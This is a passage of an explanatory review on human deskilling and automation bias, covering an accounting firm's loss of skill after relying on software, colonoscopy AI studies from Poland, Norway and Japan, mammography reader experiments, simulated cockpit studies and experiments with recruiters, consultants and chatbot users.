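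Asatiani and colleagues describe the same decline as two handovers. The firm meant to have the program carry out the task while the accountants stayed in control of it. To do that, the accountants had to understand the steps, keep their knowledge current and check the results. But the program was also good at keeping up with the law and producing correct reports, so the accountants gradually handed over control too.

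### The loop in the organisation

A second loop passes through the managers:

more reliance on the program → better results for the firm → less concern among managers → less insistence on training → less attention to the task → less skill → a harder task → more reliance on the program

The program freed the accountants for other work, so AccComp got more done with the same staff and saw no ill effects. Its managers had thought about expertise at the start and appointed one accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside training and passed the lessons on to the others. But the firm only encouraged the rest to attend outside training, and it never tested their knowledge of fixed assets. John said that nobody had recognised the risk at the time. Even if managers had seen it, they might have found it hard to justify the cost of more training while every report was correct.

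Both loops involve the accountants' attention to the task, but they need different remedies. A conscientious accountant could have broken the first by checking the program's calculations herself, whatever her managers required. To break the second, managers would have had to insist on training or practice even though the results were good. Requiring attendance might not have been enough, since Amy had tuned out during the internal sessions she attended, but a test with the program switched off would have been harder to ignore.

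Both loops went on for years because nothing in the reports revealed them. The weaker reviewer in the earlier example let some errors through, but AccComp's program made so few errors that the reports would have looked almost the same even if no one had checked its output.

The researchers did not put numbers on any of these links, so the diagram cannot predict how quickly skill declines or how much training would prevent it. They also built the diagram from the interviews it explains, so its fit with those interviews does not test it. In 2022 and 2023 they showed it to four people at two other accounting companies, who considered skill erosion a real problem and found the diagram helpful. That is some evidence that the problem extends beyond AccComp, but the four were judging whether the diagram was plausible and had no measurements of skill to compare it with.

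### Other explanations

Staff turnover is a rival explanation. The program's key user disliked the decision to drop it and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining knowledge of fixed assets. AccComp might have coped far better if they had stayed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the departure a critical loss, but argue that it mattered so much because the other accountants had already lost most of their expertise. Both explanations could be true, but a firm that relies on one specialist is vulnerable to a resignation even if nobody's skill has declined.

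Rule changes are harder to separate from skill loss. One accountant said the regulations on fixed assets changed every year. Someone who remembered everything she knew in 2008 would still have been out of date in 2015. The researchers treat the changing law as part of the task's burden and count a failure to keep up as skill erosion. They do not try to determine how much of the trouble came from new rules and how much from forgetting old ones.

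The accountants had also made frequent errors before the program arrived, so some of the errors after it left may have occurred because the job was difficult to do by hand. Nobody had measured their skill in 2008, and the researchers had no comparable group that had kept working manually. The difficulty of manual work explains slips in calculation better than it explains the missed allocation, which resulted partly from the managers' poor understanding of the program they were replacing.

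Even so, the case has strengths that a short experiment lacks. The accountants used the program for years, in their ordinary work, on tasks for which they were legally responsible. A real change at the firm revealed the loss, and few companies would have let outsiders study such a change. Because the program was reliable and followed fixed rules, the case also suggests that people can lose skills, or fail to gain them, even when their software has none of the faults peculiar to AI. In 2018 the researchers proposed comparing similar firms that had all used the program, including some that had dropped it. Testing the accountants at each firm without the program would help show whether AccComp was typical.

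### How the firm recovered

The accountants could still open old client records in the discontinued program, so they copied its forms into Excel and worked backwards to see how it had reached its figures. They studied its manual and the tax rules and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm ran workshops on example cases, had the accountants write their own manuals, and sent them to Chamber of Commerce courses, this time with compulsory attendance. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving, and Mary later recalled no longer needing to look everything up.

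If people recover a lost skill faster than they learn a new one, as Greengrass suggests, Sue should have improved faster than Amy. Asatiani and colleagues did not report how long each took, but they write that every accountant had to relearn the basics from scratch, which suggests that Sue did not easily recover her earlier skills.

AccComp then began to automate the work again, but only the repetitive parts. John thought having to understand the figures was perhaps "a good return to the roots", though he was deeply frustrated that the firm had dropped the program without an equivalent replacement. Sue now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change. John also said the manual work took so many hours that it consumed almost all of the profit margin. According to Rinta-Kahila, the accounting manager still thought the program was highly beneficial and that complacency had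 left his team unprepared.

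## Colonoscopy: detection rates without AI after doctors grew used to it

Clinics keep track of how often endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, find abnormal growths. These records can show how skilled the doctors were before they used AI, whereas nobody had measured the AccComp accountants' skill before their program arrived. In 2025, researchers used such records from Poland to compare how often doctors found growths without AI's help before and after they started using it.

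### What the doctor looks for and how the AI helps

An adenoma is a benign growth in the bowel lining that can turn into cancer. During a colonoscopy, the doctor steers a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while pulling the tube back, and removes the adenomas she finds. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, and guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%.

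The detection rate can fall because the doctor misses more adenomas or because fewer patients have any. Nobody can tell which from the rate alone, because the true number of adenomas in each patient is unknown.

Doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas in a single colonoscopy, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some adenomas never come into the camera's view, while others appear on the screen but the doctor fails to recognise them. Computer-aided detection helps only with those on the screen. The software analyses the live picture and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp, the general word for growths such as adenomas, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

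### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres installed the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. It was then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, as part of a separate trial.

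The researchers compared colonoscopies from about three months before the installation with those from the AI-off days in the three months after it. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the AI installed, so that the doctors had time to get used to it. The main comparison covers 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without AI.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
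|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% of the original rate. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89). Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, wrote that performance "fell by 6·0%", which, read literally, would mean a fall from 28.4% to 26.7%.

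This was an observational before-and-after comparison, although it was linked to a randomised trial. Random assignment by date began only after the AI was installed, so it makes AI-on days comparable with AI-off days in that later period. The reported fall depends on comparing patients from before the installation with patients from after it, and randomisation did not make those groups comparable.

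### Objections

The later group of patients had more men (45.4% against 38.0%), who tend to have more adenomas, and more people under sedation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that both differences should have raised the detection rate, though in their own data sedation made no clear difference. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered the rate, since doctors in the study found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, so these differences probably don't explain much of the fall.

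Differences that the researchers could not measure are more worrying. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. That freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients were less urgent cases, fewer of them may have had adenomas. The reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so this is hard to check. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the suspension as a possible source of bias.

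The study also did not include withdrawal times, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the lining while pulling the scope out, so its data cannot show whether the doctors had started to hurry.

With only 19 doctors, a few people can greatly affect the result. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period. The five women account for 26 of those, or about two-thirds of the fall, though there are too few doctors to draw conclusions about women and men in general. The rate fell at all four centres, from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre that started highest but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the one that started lowest. The highest centre may have fallen furthest partly because a very good few months tend to be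 followed by more ordinary ones.

Budzyń and colleagues defend the three-month window by arguing that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in so short a time for reasons other than AI. But the same reasoning makes it surprising that a few months with AI would weaken a skill built up over decades.

Margondai and colleagues relay a further objection, that if the doctors had really lost skill, the study's secondary measures would be expected to fall significantly too, and they did not. Adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of a fifth is about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the count varies so much between patients that chance could explain it (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. They are often larger, so a slightly less observant doctor might still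 see them. The steady figure is mildly reassuring about harm to patients, but its confidence interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction.

Other critics doubt that the AI helps doctors enough for them to come to depend on it. Ladabaum and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, found no benefit in a three-month trial in ordinary practice at Stanford. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, found no significant rise in adenoma detection in a randomised trial with experienced endoscopists. But Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US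 veterans' hospitals, in which the rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at sites that received the AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at sites that did not.

Doctors could depend on the software even if it didn't help them find more polyps. If a doctor searches less carefully because she expects the software to mark polyps, the ones it finds may only make up for the ones she now misses.

Budzyń and colleagues respond that the trials themselves may exaggerate the benefit of AI. In most trials, the same doctors work with AI on some patients and without it on others. If using AI makes them worse without it, the trial compares AI with a weakened version of ordinary care. In Poland, the detection rate was about three percentage points higher on days with AI than on days without it, but both rates were below the rate from before AI arrived. This could help explain why some studies in ordinary practice find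 less benefit than randomised trials do. It can't be the full explanation, because the rate at the veterans' hospitals rose over time, and Maas and colleagues found little benefit in a randomised trial.

### Lost skill, less attention or different patients

The Polish doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, which would be atrophy. They may have kept that skill but searched less carefully on days without the AI. Or they may have worked as well as ever on patients who had fewer adenomas.

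Atrophy is hard to reconcile with how much the Polish doctors were still practising. They did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI, so they were still regularly finding adenomas on their own. Even people who stop practising a physical skill take months to lose half of what they gained from training. Perceptual skills may fade faster, but the doctors would have had to lose a noticeable part of theirs within weeks, while still using them.

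Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation closer to reduced attention. They suggest that people who get used to such aids become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without them. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. In another letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov interpret this as doctors waiting for the AI's boxes to appear instead of searching the lining systematically. Such a habit could form quickly and persist when the AI is off, but the experiment did not test this.

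Van de Sande and colleagues give a more favourable version of this account. Doctors who rely on the AI to spot polyps may put their effort into exposing more of the lining, including its blind spots, and into judging which growths matter. That would be sensible while the AI is running but a problem on days when it is off. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, but the Polish doctors already had that on every AI-off day, and their performance on those days fell. If the decline comes from a habit of searching less, switching the AI off may not be enough unless doctors also get some feedback on what they missed.

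The rate with the AI on, 25.3%, might look like a way to decide between these explanations. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, the rate should have fallen even with the AI's help, and it did, though not by a statistically significant amount. But it would also have fallen if the doctors had got worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss. Other kinds of data would separate the explanations better:

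| Cause of the fall | A second doctor repeats the examination | Doctors take a test on recorded video | The clinic removes the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability to recognise adenomas | First doctor misses a larger share than before | Scores fall | Rate recovers gradually with practice |
| Less careful searching | First doctor misses a larger share than before | Scores hold up, because people concentrate during a test | Rate may recover quickly |
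| Patients with fewer adenomas | First doctor misses the same share as before | Scores hold up | Removal makes no difference |

Repeat examinations are especially useful because they measure the share of adenomas that a doctor misses, which depends much less on how many the patients have. Detection rates from similar centres that never installed the AI would also help. If those rates fell in the same months, a change in the patients or the suspension of screening would more likely explain the decline. The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly gave AI to some doctors but not others, then tested all of them without it.

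On present evidence, less careful searching and a change in the patients both seem more likely than a real loss of perceptual skill.

### Results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when clinics remove the AI. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and did 5,013 colonoscopies in all. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure Norway's national registry uses as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate.

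| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Three of the experienced doctors had lower detection rates at the end and three had higher ones, as one would expect from chance alone. The odds ratio for this group was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The low end corresponds to a fall of about five percentage points, so the study is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one but can't rule out a slightly smaller one.

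Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may be compatible. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might last only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill.

Other explanations could also reconcile the results. The AI did not raise the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, and some doctors in the study found its sound signal disturbing, so the experienced doctors may never have relied on it enough to be affected. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are probably the easiest to overlook. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average about a year and a half after their first, so ordinary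 progress could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors, like the Polish ones, worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 2,356 patients from the AI rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the others. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved, and those who started lower showed no clear change. If alternating between working with and without AI were enough to make doctors worse, these doctors should have got worse too.

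However, doctors could have improved for many reasons over three years, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The patients may also have been imperfectly matched. In a letter to the journal, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that the boxes might distract doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. It attributes the gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, since the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and would have been hard to miss even without AI. That is plausible, but it also weakens the study's main result. If patients with more disease tended to go to the rooms without AI, they could have helped keep the detection rate there high.

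### Doctors who trained with the AI

All 19 Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before the AI arrived. A trainee who learns with the AI's boxes on the screen may instead never learn to search without them. Orzeszko and colleagues looked for this problem in the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six newly trained endoscopists did after training, all without AI. Three of the six had trained with the same AI system that the Polish centres used, and three had trained without any.

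The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%). These results are the opposite of what never-skilling would produce. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to examine the bowel thoroughly. Consistent with this, the AI-trained doctors spent about a minute longer on withdrawal, though withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the colonoscopies.

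With three doctors on each side, though, the difference could easily be due to which doctors were in each group. Six thousand patients make each doctor's rate precise, but they can't show whether three other trainees would have had similar rates. The doctors also weren't randomly assigned to their training. Randomised trials with trainees exist, but they test performance while the AI is on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, pools five such trials with 3,158 patients and finds that trainees and less experienced doctors detect more adenomas with AI. It lists their later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

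Sánchez (2026) reviewed medical diagnosis as a whole in *Augmentation or erosion?* and found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. The search ran until August 2026 and missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it may also have missed work on X-rays, mammograms or other images. The mammogram experiments in the review test whether readers follow wrong advice while the AI is on, and do not track their unaided performance over time.

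## Mammogram readers and others given wrong advice: how automation bias hides errors

The Polish colonoscopy study could not distinguish less careful searching from lost skill, partly because nobody knew how many adenomas each patient had. Researchers who study mammograms (breast X-rays) can avoid this problem by choosing images whose correct reading they already know, attaching a wrong suggestion and counting how many readers follow it.

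*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to very probably cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced these suggestions, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

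| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have thought its beginners were as good as its experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still got fewer than half of the cases right.

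The experiment probably overstates the danger in ordinary screening. Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The researchers also compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, but not ratings made without any, so the radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes alone.

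### What newer reader studies found

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI product, while cameras tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with the AI. With the AI, their eyes also settled on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 when they read alone.

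Readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked when they could see its output, and only 21% when they could not. This was less expected, because readers who simply followed the AI would have called more of these women back for tests. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did so once they could see its suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. A low score next to a mark may reassure a worried reader. Readers may also have been less inclined to call women back in the second round, which would lower the share of cancers they caught and raise the share of normal cases they cleared. Everyone read without the AI first, so the study cannot rule this out.

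Experience protects people better in some tasks than in others. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents early in their training chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right, but in only 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior residents did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with right ones (90.7%). The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, which may have made them easy for senior residents to spot.

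*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers of brain scans, found a similar pattern for false alarms. Of the scans the AI wrongly marked, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

Readers also don't always trust a machine more than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Most corrections removed false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, the radiologists cancelled 193 of 394 false alarms but caught the cancer in only 20 of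 the 52 readings where the first reader had missed one. When the first reader misses a cancer, there is no mark to direct the second reader to it, as there is with a false alarm.

In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to trust advice too much.

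Readers who miss more of the AI's errors can still find more cancers overall if the AI marks enough cancers they would have overlooked. This seems to have happened in a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, which Sánchez's review also covers. Readers with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that came to light between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), so the higher detection rate did not come with more missed cancers.

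### Missed events and wrong instructions in a simulated cockpit

Psychologists had measured both omission and commission errors long before these studies. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students did a simulated flying task in which they followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the computer could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

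The computer failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, students who had the computer missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the computer gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. Students with the computer followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

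The students failed to check the computer even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overconfidence in the computer does not explain these errors.

According to the paper's abstract, the unaided students did better, but this was true only of the events on which the computer failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the computer averaged 88.67 correct responses and the others averaged 83.68. The aided group got about 11 more events right than the unaided group on the 88 where the computer was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. At those rates, the computer would have had to be wrong about one time in five to stop being useful, although the students might then have relied on it less.

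Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, showed that people's attention depends on how steady a system's performance is. Forty people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

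This difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Complacency in this experiment therefore looks more like a decision, perhaps an unconscious one, about where to direct limited attention than an inability to monitor. A system that always behaves the same way is an obvious one to watch less closely. Pilots, radiologists and accountants nearly always have other tasks that need their attention.

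### Why a better tool's errors are harder to catch

A reviewer checking a tool with a 20% error rate finds a mistake in one of every five cases on average, but with a 1% error rate she checks a hundred cases to find one, and the other 99 checks feel like wasted effort. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models this intuition mathematically, using the example of a recruiter deciding whether a candidate is good.

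The tool gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Its precision is a, where a = 1 means that the score is worthless and higher values mean that it is more informative. If a share p of all candidates are good, the chance that this one is good is:

P = s^(a−1) × p ÷ [s^(a−1) × p + (1−s)^(a−1) × (1−p)]

The recruiter can examine the application herself, which always gives the right answer but takes effort C, measured as a fraction of the value she places on a correct decision. Examining it is worth the effort only when P lies between C and 1 − C. Otherwise she is sure enough to go with the tool.

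Suppose that half the candidates are good, checking costs 0.1 and one candidate scores 0.8. With a precision of 2, the chance that he is good is 80%, so the recruiter checks and gets the decision right. With a precision of 3, the same score means a 94% chance. She now accepts him unchecked and is wrong 6% of the time. Over all candidates, the formulas give these results:

| Precision of the tool | Tool's own error rate | Cases the recruiter leaves unchecked | Share of the tool's errors that get through | Final error rate |
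|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 59% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90% | 21% | 0.7% |

When the tool's error rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, the final error rate goes up. An even better tool lowers it again, but the share of the tool's errors that go uncaught keeps rising. The recruiter's skill is the same in every row. Her behavior is also sensible from her point of view, since checking would be a greater burden to her than the occasional mistake. An employer or a patient who bears the full consequences of the mistake may disagree.

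The model treats human checking as perfect, so it overstates how well a recruiter with a poor tool would perform. It also treats inattention as a choice, but the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited suggest that inattention is often involuntary.

Giving less attention to cases that a tool marks as safe can be a reasonable use of time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, found that radiologists spent less time on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, and presented this as a better allocation of their time. But a cancer that the AI had wrongly tagged as normal would also get a shorter look.

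### Recruiters with a good tool and consultants with a misleading one

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software job. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their mathematics, so he could compare the recruiters' choices with real scores. He told one group of recruiters that their AI was right about 85% of the time and another that it was right about 75% of the time. A third group had a perfect AI, and a fourth had none.

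Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time on each application, followed the recommendation more automatically and were less accurate than those whose AI was 75% accurate. The group with the weaker AI also improved over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference, so experience did not protect them the way it protected the senior radiology residents.

But the loss of accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker one and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI alone would have scored 85%, so on balance its users lost accuracy by overruling it. Collins also notes that the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, which may have influenced people more than the percentages did, and that the result on the planned accuracy measure was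 only just statistically significant. He finds the drop in time and effort more believable than the drop in accuracy.

Collins concludes that simple predictions like this one do not need a human reviewer. A reviewer is more valuable when a person could find something the tool misses. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that included such a task. About half of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants who took part worked on a brand strategy case, chosen because it lay beyond GPT-4, then the most capable model. GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet figures correctly but missed a crucial insight in the interview notes (HBS AI Institute, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us*, 2026).

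| Consultants | Correct answers | Average time | Rating for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| With GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The paper reports that, overall, consultants with AI were "19% less likely to produce correct solutions". The gap is 19 percentage points, so they were about 23% less likely to be right than consultants without AI. Later models might well solve this case, but they will have other weaknesses that users will also have trouble finding in advance.

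The group that was wrong most often also received the highest ratings for coherence. A manager who judged the work by its coherence or by time-sheets would have preferred that group.

### Doctors, chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

A chatbot's diagnosis can take more work to check than a mark on an image. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at one area, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning she would have needed to reach it alone. Sánchez offers this as an untested hypothesis for why AI support has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis.

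One trial in his review gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the model's advice on three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though everyone had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

Doctors also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on difficult cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. Making doctors more suspicious of AI could therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

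Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied the same behaviour using a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave let people consult an AI assistant whose answers were sometimes wrong. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting the assistant's answers with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought.

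Across three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts, people's accuracy rose and fell with the AI's. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the experiment with incentives, the rate at which people rejected wrong answers rose from 20% to 42%, so people still failed to reject more than half of them. Shaw and Nave found that people surrendered more to the AI if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that people who used the AI also became more confident, even after it had made mistakes.

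"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this. People who find such puzzles hard may have good reason to think the AI is better at them, and following it would then be a judgement about which source to trust. But checking the bat-and-ball answer takes only a few seconds of arithmetic, so many of these people probably could have caught the errors if they had tried.

### Lapses in checking and lost skill

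These experiments show people failing to use a skill rather than losing it. The flight students used their computer for little more than an hour, and the consultants spent about half an hour on their case, which is too little time for anyone's abilities to atrophy. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the unaided groups also indicate what the others could have done alone.

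The evidence from Taib and colleagues is especially clear because the same readers had found a median of 71% of those cancers without the AI six weeks earlier. That earlier reading serves as the tool-off test, which distinguishes a lapse from a missing skill.

The cause of beginners' errors is less clear. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' experiment, the junior residents put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group even when the AI's estimate was correct. Some of them had evidently not yet learned to classify such cases, so they had little knowledge with which to recognize a wrong estimate, and checking more carefully would not have helped them much.

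Lapses and lost skill could still reinforce each other, as in the loop that the AccComp researchers drew. People who check less also practise less, and as they lose skill, they have more reason to accept the next answer. Greengrass uses the term "design inversion" for support that worsens the weakness it was meant to make up for, and he expects this to happen both within a single case and cumulatively over many. In his account, the doctor may hand over the diagnosis and also stop asking herself whether the reasoning is good enough.

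Inexperienced readers followed the advice most in three of the imaging studies, which is some evidence that people with less skill rely on advice more. But inexperienced readers may also be less confident or less willing to contradict an expert system. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a small mammography study, found no significant difference in errors between readers with more and less experience of the task.

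None of these experiments tests the full loop. Yao notes that research on delegating to AI has tested people in short sessions while they had the tool, and Greengrass offers his account as a hypothesis to be tested. The colonoscopy study measured doctors' unaided work after a few months with AI, but not how readily each doctor accepted wrong prompts.

A proper test would randomly assign people to work with or without a tool for many months. At the start and the end, the researchers would plant errors in the tool's advice and test everyone's skill without the tool. If accepting wrong advice and losing skill reinforce each other, the people who accept the most wrong answers at the start should lose the most unaided skill and accept even more wrong answers at the end.

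### Remedies and their costs

Warnings and general training have a poor record of preventing these errors. The flight students made them despite knowing that their computer could fail. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course and still reasoned worse when the advice was wrong. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In the small mammography study, neither explaining the AI's suggestions nor trying to shape readers' attitude to the AI beforehand made a significant difference to their errors. Readers were wrong 72% of the time when they consulted a wrong suggestion.

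People can learn to use a tool without learning to doubt it. The consultants who received the overview of prompting did worse than those who had GPT-4 alone, though with about 120 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance. Training on a tool's failures seems more promising. Before Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, the second readers practised on ten sample cases and studied a one-page summary of the AI's common mistakes. They then corrected the AI's errors more readily than those of human colleagues. But all of them had this preparation, so the experiment could not measure how much it helped.

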